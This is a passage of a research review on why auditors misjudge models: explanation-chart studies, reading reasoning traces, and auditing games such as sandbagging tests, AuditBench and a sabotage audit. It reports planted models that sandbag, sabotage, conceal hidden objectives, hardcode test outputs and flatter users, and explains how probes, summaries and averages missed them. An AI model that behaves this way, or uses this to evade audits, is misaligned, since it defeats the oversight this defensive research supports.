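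Accuracy, confidence and reliance are separate measurements. Accuracy is whether people find a flaw or answer questions about the model correctly. Confidence is how sure they are. Reliance is whether they go along with the model, for instance by adopting its prediction or calling it ready for use. Many studies also ask people how much they trust the model, but someone can report little trust and still follow its advice. False trust means accepting a model or its output as correct or safe when it is not.

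### Faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work. They built several of these problems into data from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Then they watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine the data and a model with an explanation tool and a printed tutorial.

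Six of the 11 used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which is simple enough to draw. The other five used SHAP, which explains a more complex model after training. Both tools break one person's score into contributions from each input:

$$\text{score} = b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Here $b$ is a starting value, and $c_1$ might be the contribution of the person's age. In a GAM, that contribution depends on age alone, so the software can plot it as a curve. SHAP calculates each contribution as a fair share of the credit for one prediction.

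Four of the problems were faults in the data that a careful reader could have suspected from the charts.

| Fault | How it entered the data | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages | The age of 10% of high earners became 38, the average, so predictions jumped at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Education appeared twice, in words and as a number, which split its importance | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly hours fell into broad bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
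| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." counted as different employers | 1 of 11 |

The 11 participants found a fault in only 11 of 44 chances, even with generous scoring that counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. They did better on two questions that more or less pointed to the problem. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight realised that they could not improve the model much by looking at 20 of its mistakes.

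Despite what they had missed, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0, on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant noticed the jump at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test and SHAP both used the altered ages, so the match was not evidence that the ages were right.

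Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. That is a sensible reason to expect few bugs in the code, but it is not evidence about the data someone feeds into it. The charts were also easy to misread because their axis ranges differed, and many participants compared them without noticing this.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw ordinary charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the content. Yet they did not voice suspicions significantly more often or rate the model as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

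Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% of participants could accurately describe what its score axis measured, and about half misunderstood it entirely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. Participants who felt more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). However, the accuracy questions asked for facts such as which input ranked third, and someone can answer those correctly without suspecting that the data behind the chart is wrong.

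The 2020 study had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether the tools caused any of these errors. The participants might have missed just as much without them.

### The same questions without a tool

Four years later, in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group with no built-in explanations. They divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave them the census data with two of the faults from the earlier study, the altered ages and the repeated education column. The comparison group used an ordinary programming notebook. Two groups had static charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

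| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

The scores with the tools are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct and random guessing would average 40%. Many participants chose a wrong option that looked right at a glance at the charts or one that fitted common beliefs about income.

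Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People get a plausible answer from a chart within seconds, so they stop looking. The group without a tool had to read documentation and write code, and saw more of the data while doing so. The researchers had hoped that interactive features would encourage people to think harder. Participants reported more effort with them than with static charts but answered no more accurately, and some found the controls a burden.

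The time difference alone proves little, because writing code takes longer than looking at a chart. The group without a tool also opened about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts, which might have helped. But the groups with interactive tools opened at least as many and still scored about 41%, so hints are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In this experiment, people who answered more accurately were slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.25). They were also more likely to suspect errors in the data and less willing to use the model for real decisions, such as approving loans. These correlations pool all five groups, and the group without a tool was both the most accurate and the most cautious. That could produce the pattern even if doubtful people did no better than confident people within each group, so the correlations don't show that doubt makes people more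 accurate.

### Whether experience reduced the errors

In the 2020 survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, though this correlation was weak (−0.27). But one participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

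In the 2024 experiment, people who had spent more hours with explanation tools were only slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked right on the chart. Experience accounted for about 9% of the variation in how often people chose it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Each participant used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers while thinking aloud, then answered ten questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, with nearly identical confidence (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7). With so few people and such varied scores, the gap could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that the experts were more accurate.

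Novices studied every SHAP chart closely, went back to the charts before answering and tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth. Experts formed their own theories about the data, skimmed the charts and ignored many of them. Several experts noticed suspicious patterns that came from the data or the model, but blamed SHAP and trusted it even less. Only two correctly identified the source of the problem. An auditor who wrongly blamed the tool could dismiss a real warning as a quirk of the software.

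So experience changed the kind of errors people made more than it reduced them. The "experts" were also quite junior. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, and the researchers classed people as experts mainly by their score on an AI knowledge test, which they checked in an interview.

Naqvi and colleagues first recruited people through public forums and received 400 responses with high test scores. When they interviewed these people, they found that most knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. The surveys of 2020 and 2024 also recruited through social media and used people's own ratings of their experience. Some of their "practitioners" may have had little experience, which would make experience look less useful than it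 is.

### When more detail makes a bad model look better

Showing people more of how a model works does not always help them judge when to follow it. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs a model used and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few inputs, but neither change affected how willing they were to follow the model. Seeing too much of the workings could even lead people to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them.

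Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested what happens when the added detail is accurate but useless. Their model used a single rule to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was high, at 93.7%, but lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

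The researchers recruited 83 people online and asked each to judge eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the system. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of that plus charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates. These profiles gave the candidates' real exam results but not the model's predictions, which helped hide the rule.

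The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When people in the third group judged a candidate wrongly, they had followed the model in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least information, and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups.

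In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups given more information. Across all groups, only three participants partly worked out what drove the predictions, and none worked it out fully. Both groups given more information rated fairness between races higher than the first group did. The differences between the groups in their ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics were small enough to be chance.

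The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows that people can take the amount of information as a sign of quality. It does not show that detail is harmful in general, because they chose the extra material to make the model look good. A table of pass rates by race would also have been extra detail, and it would have revealed the rule immediately. For an auditor, the accuracy figure is probably the most familiar way to be misled, since a dashboard can report it correctly but omit the simple baseline that would make it look poor.

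### Clearer charts of a biased model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a biased model less when its explanations were clearer. The study used online surveys with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw seven loan decisions by a model that favoured men. In one test, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The explanations used the same inputs and decisions but came in six chart styles from existing tools.

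Readers understood the model much better when charts showed how strongly, and in which direction, each input influenced the model's decision. Their average comprehension score was 39, compared with 23 when they had to infer this from curves or rules. People were only moderately good at judging their own understanding, with a correlation of 0.33 between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they actually did.

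People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). A statistical analysis suggested that this was because they perceived more bias in it. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which together imply a drop of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no clear effect of its own on trust.

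Three further experiments tested whether these links were causal. Kaufman and colleagues report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

In one experiment, researchers added explicit numbers to a chart so that readers no longer had to work out each input's effect themselves. Comprehension rose (*d* = 0.68), people perceived a little more bias (0.22), and trust fell a little (−0.26). In another, they kept the chart but replaced the biased model with a fairer one, and trust rose (0.44). Greater understanding reduced trust in the first experiment because there was a real bias to discover, so it doesn't always have that effect.

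In the remaining experiment, the researchers showed everyone the same biased model, but one version of the chart had no axes and the other had additional plots that appeared when the reader pointed at an input. With the busier version, people perceived slightly less bias (−0.27) and trusted the model slightly more (0.20), although their comprehension was almost the same. A designer who tested only whether users understood the chart would therefore have missed the change in their judgement.

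Self-interest affected trust much more than any of the designs did. Trust was far higher (*d* = 1.26) when people thought the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. An auditor has no loan at stake but may want a particular verdict for other reasons, such as a release date.

Practitioners in the 2024 experiment were less accurate with explanation charts than without them. In the 2025 study, Kaufman and colleagues gave everyone a chart and found that better charts raised accuracy. These findings are compatible, because a good chart may be better than a poor one and still discourage people from looking at the data.

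### Reading a model's reasoning

Auditors of language models spend much of their time reading text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors search these reasoning traces for signs of what the model was trying to do. Traces are easier to read than charts, but they can still mislead readers.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people spot flaws in such reasoning. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model write step-by-step reasoning for a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They checked that the reasoning was sound, then edited most of the explanations to introduce one error each. The error was a missing step or fact that the reasoning needed, a contradiction within the reasoning, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the picture or text. Each of 800 online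 workers read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Readers missed about a third of the contradictions and hallucinations and three fifths of the omissions. People who read a trace for another purpose may miss more, because the survey asked its readers directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

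People who missed an error rated the verdict and the system almost as highly as people who had read sound reasoning. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the reader missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. Omissions led to more false trust because more people missed them, not because they were more persuasive once missed. Among readers who missed the error, about 45% gave a high rating when it was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction and 39% when it was a hallucination.

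The more people agreed with the verdict, the more trust they reported (a correlation of 0.82) and the less likely they were to report an error (−0.29). Perhaps people read less critically when they agree with the conclusion, or perhaps finding an error makes them agree with it less. Park and colleagues say their results do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. Either way, an auditor who already believes a model is safe should be wary of how convincing its reasoning seems.

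The researchers also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Readers were less likely to report an error when the tone was more confident (50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones), but their agreement and reported trust barely changed. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

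An auditor might ask a judge model to check the reasoning too. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models and found a similar weakness, with the models catching 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. In one comparison of prompts, the detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a list of the types of error, while the false alarm rate stayed the same. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but half of the sound explanations were also flagged. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that these models normally produce, so a judge model with a general prompt could easily miss the same fault that an auditor is most likely to miss.

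A reader who caught every such error would know only that the text was consistent and complete. Auditors also want to know whether the written steps led to the answer, because a model can produce sound reasoning that had little influence on what it did. Park and colleagues deliberately excluded that question, so someone could do well on their test without being able to tell whether the written reasoning had influenced the answer.

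### How far the findings apply to safety auditors

Auditors have several advantages over the people in these studies. They know their tools, can work on one model for days or weeks, may have colleagues check their conclusions, and can run their own tests. An auditor who suspected the bar exam model could change a candidate's race, run the model again and see the prediction flip. The online participants had only the page in front of them. Auditors would probably miss such a crude rule less often than the participants did.

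The models in these studies were also far simpler than the ones auditors examine. The loan model used five inputs, while a sparse autoencoder can have a million features. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the loan model, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's faults. Auditors can therefore overlook more and are less likely to discover their mistakes later. Park and colleagues' workers each read one short explanation, while an auditor's attention could well decline over a long day of reading mostly harmless transcripts.

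Auditors will probably make fewer errors that come from inexperience, such as not knowing what a score axis measures. Training is less likely to help with omissions, which the AI judges often overlooked too. Anyone can also stop searching once they have a quick, plausible answer, particularly near a deadline.

Even the three interpretability researchers in Kim and colleagues' study missed up to a third of the features that had no coherent pattern. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that specialists make this kind of error often enough to be worth measuring.

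The percentages from lay participants and data scientists are therefore poor estimates of how often auditors make wrong judgements. They are more useful for choosing which designs to test on auditors first. Good candidates include an accuracy figure without a baseline and a confidently worded summary from a judge model.

Most of these studies are also biased towards distrust in how they measure good judgement. Nearly all the models were flawed, so a participant who distrusted everything would have seemed perceptive. The same habit would lead an auditor to fail harmless models. Some people in Kaufman and colleagues' surveys called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs, and 15.5% of Park and colleagues' readers reported errors in sound reasoning.

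## Whether tools help investigators reach the right verdict

Auditing games resemble real audits more than experiments with charts and written explanations do. One group, the red team, trains a behaviour into a language model, and investigators then try to discover it with limited tools and time. Because the red team knows the answer, the organisers can mark the investigators' verdict right or wrong, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

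In some games, investigators have to name the behaviour. In others, they have to pick out the harmful models from a set that includes harmless ones, and only these games can measure how often investigators raise false alarms.

### Human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams auditing the model found the objective. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) attributes their success to inspecting the active features.

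This is encouraging for feature displays, but the game had no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it did not test for false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look weak. A red team supplied five models and their test results. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test, and three were harmless. The investigators, a "blue team" of three or four people, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give both sandbaggers at least 90% and each harmless model at most 50%, and a referee had to rate their evidence as reasonably clear.

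In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

| Model | Truth | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
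| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

After the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It had flagged all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, a sandbagger. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team's percentages may be exaggerated, but its recommendation to deploy Cedar was plainly wrong.

Even the team's correct verdict on Oak was based partly on the wrong evidence. Oak was sandbagging on a set of hacking puzzles but not on a set of reasoning tasks. The team was 75% sure that it was sandbagging on the puzzles and 92% sure that it was doing so on the reasoning tasks.

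### How the blue team misread its evidence

Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the blue team expected it to be more capable. When Yew repeated commands that had already failed, as a weak model might, the team found this suspicious.

The red team had trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. An AI agent that analysed the transcripts for the blue team reported "strong evidence of sandbagging". It cited nonsensical arithmetic and Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test, which it described as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Someone who already suspects a model of sandbagging can explain almost any score this way.

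Most of the team's estimates in the first phase came from changing the prompt and looking for surprising improvements in the score. The scores of harmless models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. The team never found a principled way to tell suspicious improvements from innocent ones.

The team did have good evidence against Cedar from deception probes, which are simple classifiers that score a model's activations as honest or deceptive. Cedar scored high for deception on many tests, and did so more consistently than any other model. But the team wasn't sure what the probes were detecting, so it gave their results little weight.

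There were good reasons for this caution. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when researchers later used a larger set. The team had also tested the probes on Oak and rightly discarded them. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that the team could have become more confident in some of the probes, though probably not certain, by looking more closely at which words set them off.

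In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to see whether their scores would rise sharply. This exposed Cedar's sandbagging and made the team less suspicious of Maple. But the team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no effect on the puzzles and cut its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, giving up the one verdict it had got right. Training on those other tasks could not detect Oak's sandbagging, but later analysis showed that training on a hacking puzzle would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

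In an easier trial game, where the harmless models had no odd habits, the same approach produced no false alarms. The two games had only one blue team and ten models between them, too few to estimate auditors' error rate, but they show that specialists can flag harmless models and miss harmful ones even with weeks to work.

### An auditor who looked past the averages

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. Two other models were harmless. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two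 hours to judge the five models.

Bowman judged all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated audit's overall report and average scores would have exposed only one saboteur.

The evidence against the other two was in the audit's output. The summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summary left it out. It was also hard to see in the averages, because all five models, including the harmless ones, often misbehaved in erratic ways. Bowman found most of the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the highest scores, and a scale for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

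An average score is a poor way to find rare but serious acts. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04, but a list sorted by score puts all ten at the top.

This is a rare test of a working auditor, but it involved one person and models that did not try to hide. Bowman was also one of the researchers who reported the study. The averages would have been enough to catch all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models that Anthropic releases.

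### AuditBench

Games with human investigators are expensive, and people cannot replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 target models for investigator agents to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, two on conversations that demonstrated it and two on invented documents that described it. The team then trained all four not to confess, using examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. One model in each pair also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made it more secretive.

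The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 tool configurations it could chat with the target and add to the target's standing instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model rated any of them correct. The team ran each configuration 16 times on each target, which made 896 runs per configuration.

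| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the agent has begun. These three techniques did best when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the target's responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the techniques succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, about the same as chat alone. Honesty steering changes the target's activations to try to make it more honest.

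Automatic user sampling helped agents detect "Contextual Optimism", in which models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents with chat alone rarely found this behaviour. With automatic user sampling, the target model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. Agents then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

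The generous scoring let an agent make nine false accusations and still succeed. AuditBench also has no harmless models, so its rates measure how often agents find a planted behaviour but not how often they would raise a false alarm.

The results depended heavily on how the target model had learned its behaviour. Automatic text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the more secretive of those conversation-trained models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real model might acquire a dangerous behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that the best tool in the table will work best in practice.

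The published results come from a second round of experiments. In the first round, a data error had taught some target models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. The team discovered this by scanning the agents' transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

### Tools that agents barely used

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without an investigator agent. Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent, which the team calls the "tool-to-agent gap". Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because in one of these tests a judge model was told the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. That is much easier than working out the behaviour from the output.

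One explanation for the gap is that agents made little use of the tools. Agents given manual text completion never called it in two thirds of the runs. On some models trained on documents, the automatic version reliably exposed the behaviour, but agents with the manual version found the behaviour in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often gave the target an opening it would probably have written anyway, so they learned little from its answer.

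The automatic tools generated the prompts, and the agent could still give a hint about what to look for. Someone who tested only the manual versions might have concluded that the techniques were useless.

### Petri summaries that set the agenda

Noisy output can also distract an agent from a search that would have succeeded. For each target, the Petri tool let the agent read the 50 transcripts that had scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour, or summaries of them. Most of the transcripts came from scenarios about opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with many of the hidden behaviours.

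Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. In half of their runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. The chat-only agents almost never raised that idea. This pattern resembles anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives.

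One hidden behaviour was a strong concern for animal welfare, which led the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Agents with chat alone found it in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with Petri found it in only 37. The agents with Petri could still have discovered it by chatting, so they had apparently relied on the summaries instead of a method that worked.

Petri's summaries helped when they contained the right clue. Agents with Petri identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. Relying on one set of Petri scenarios is therefore risky. Slater and colleagues had already found that Petri's scores can depend heavily on what the investigator receives.

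Agents can fixate on an idea even when no summary suggests it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Separate agents can start with different ideas, so one agent's bad first guess doesn't have to determine the outcome.

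Honesty steering created false leads more directly, because the steered targets often confessed to faults they did not have. Agents noticed that these answers differed from the ordinary ones and investigated the confessions. On the easiest group of targets, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with chat alone, and Petri lowered it by 5.

### Good evidence and the wrong hypothesis

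Sometimes an agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases, then presenting it as a complete solution. The autoencoder tool showed a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating.

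Another model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. More evidence of the same kind would probably not have helped them, because they had already seen the pattern.

In another case, autoencoder features did lead agents to the answer. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. On the version trained on documents and the less secretive form of denial, agents discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder tool, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The tool displayed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agents questioned the model about policy until its bias became clear.

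The labels may have been more useful here because they suggested an obvious next question. An agent that sees "AI regulation" can ask the model about AI regulation, but one that sees a label about programming formats still has to imagine how a model might cheat.

The improvement from 1 successful run to 8 is unlikely to be pure chance, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a success. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successful runs out of 16. Overall, autoencoders provided little benefit on any of the four groups of targets.

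### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

An auditing game needs a planted behaviour so that someone knows the answer, but planting it can leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tried to make the models show each quirk about equally often, but interpretability tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had blended them into a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards.

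*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easily investigators can audit it, though this doesn't establish that realism causes the difference.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

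The team then gave a predictor agent a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools, a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that described the model's activations in ordinary language. Predictors with any of the tools were no more accurate than those that only read the transcript. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

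The tools' output improved some of the predictors' answers, but cases where it misled them or left out what mattered offset these gains. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. For one of the tools, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

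Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they show up as content that does not belong in the conversation. This may explain the success with AI regulation, since the autoencoder tool found features related to it while the model answered generic questions. In the random-number example, the words that caused the mistake were already in the prompt, so a feature for them would not have looked unusual.

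Defenders of interpretability tools argue that the tools' main purpose is to suggest hypotheses to be tested by other means. A prediction test could miss that benefit. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether tools help in this way, but they show why a tool's suggestions should be compared with what an investigator would have thought of without it.

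The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more capable than AuditBench's investigator, so a weak investigator is probably not the only reason interpretability tools fail to help. But the predictors could not run experiments, while a real auditor could have renamed the inputs and seen the error disappear.

### What human auditors might do differently

Too few people have played these games to measure how much any one tool helps a human auditor. AuditBench has far more runs, but they use AI agents, and it is uncertain whether tests of tools with agents predict how well the tools would help people. Each explanation for the tool-to-agent gap could apply differently to a person.

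An experienced programmer might think of hardcoded tests as soon as they saw the feature about programming formats. But they would struggle to read 100 responses in a batch, and the most successful tools were so useful to the agent because it could do this. A summary may also anchor a person more than the agent, because the person has less time to look elsewhere, or less, because the person has learned to distrust such summaries. Bowman was not misled by an overall report that left out the sabotage, because he habitually opened individual transcripts. His game did not test a report that offered a convincing false lead.

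## Finding faults by inspecting the tool

An auditing game takes a lot of specialists' time, and when the investigators reach a wrong verdict, it may not be clear which part of a tool misled them. Inspection takes less time and needs few test users or none. Someone who knows the tool systematically checks it for features that could mislead its users. This produces a list of suspected faults but doesn't measure how often they lead to wrong verdicts.

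Suppose an auditor uses Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation harness, to compare two models on 300 multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry. The auditor's organisation has already judged model A safe to release. The auditor now has to report whether the knowledge of A's successor, model B, exceeds A's by enough to require extra safeguards.

The auditor and the models are invented, but the features of Inspect come from its 2026 documentation. The analysis is only an illustration. An analyst working from documentation can miss real faults or report faults that the software already guards against. A brief search found no published cognitive-dimensions analysis of a safety-evaluation harness or a language-model interpretability tool, but one may exist.

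### Applying the cognitive dimensions

A cognitive-dimensions analysis begins by identifying what the user is doing. In their 1998 tutorial, Green and Blackwell distinguish four activities, and the auditor does all of them. Testing another model is incrementation, because it adds to the existing results. Copying scores into the written verdict is transcription, changing the scoring rule is modification, and reading answers to find out why B scored low is exploration.

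Designers can easily make wrong assumptions about what users will be doing. Green and Blackwell describe a British research-funding form that asked for colleagues' names in one section and their details in a later one. The details had to be in the same order as the names, which were not visible from the later section. This would suit someone copying from finished notes, but applicants were collecting the details from scraps of paper, old emails and hasty phone calls.

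Green and Blackwell rate how each property affects each activity. Applied to the auditor's work, some of their ratings are:

| What the auditor is doing | Effect of viscosity | Effect of hidden dependencies | Need for good visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying scores into the verdict | Tolerable | Tolerable | Low |
| Testing another model | Tolerable | Tolerable | Low |
| Changing the scoring rule | Damaging | Damaging | High |
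| Reading answers to explain a low score | Damaging | Tolerable if the job is small | High |

They rate premature commitment as harmful in all four activities.

The inspector then describes the notation, which is what the user reads and writes, and the environment, which is the set of tools for working on it. In Inspect, the notation includes commands, settings and scores, and the environment includes the command line and the log viewer. The inspector also lists any "sub-devices", such as a spreadsheet the auditor copies scores into. Someone who inspected only the log viewer would miss mistakes made in the spreadsheet.

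Next, the inspector goes through the dimensions one at a time, asking how each affects the activity. *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (Blackwell, Britton and colleagues, 2001) describes a project that compared two specification languages using only a few dimensions that looked relevant. Its researchers concluded that choosing a subset in advance may be unhelpful. The five dimensions applied to Inspect below would therefore be only part of a full inspection.

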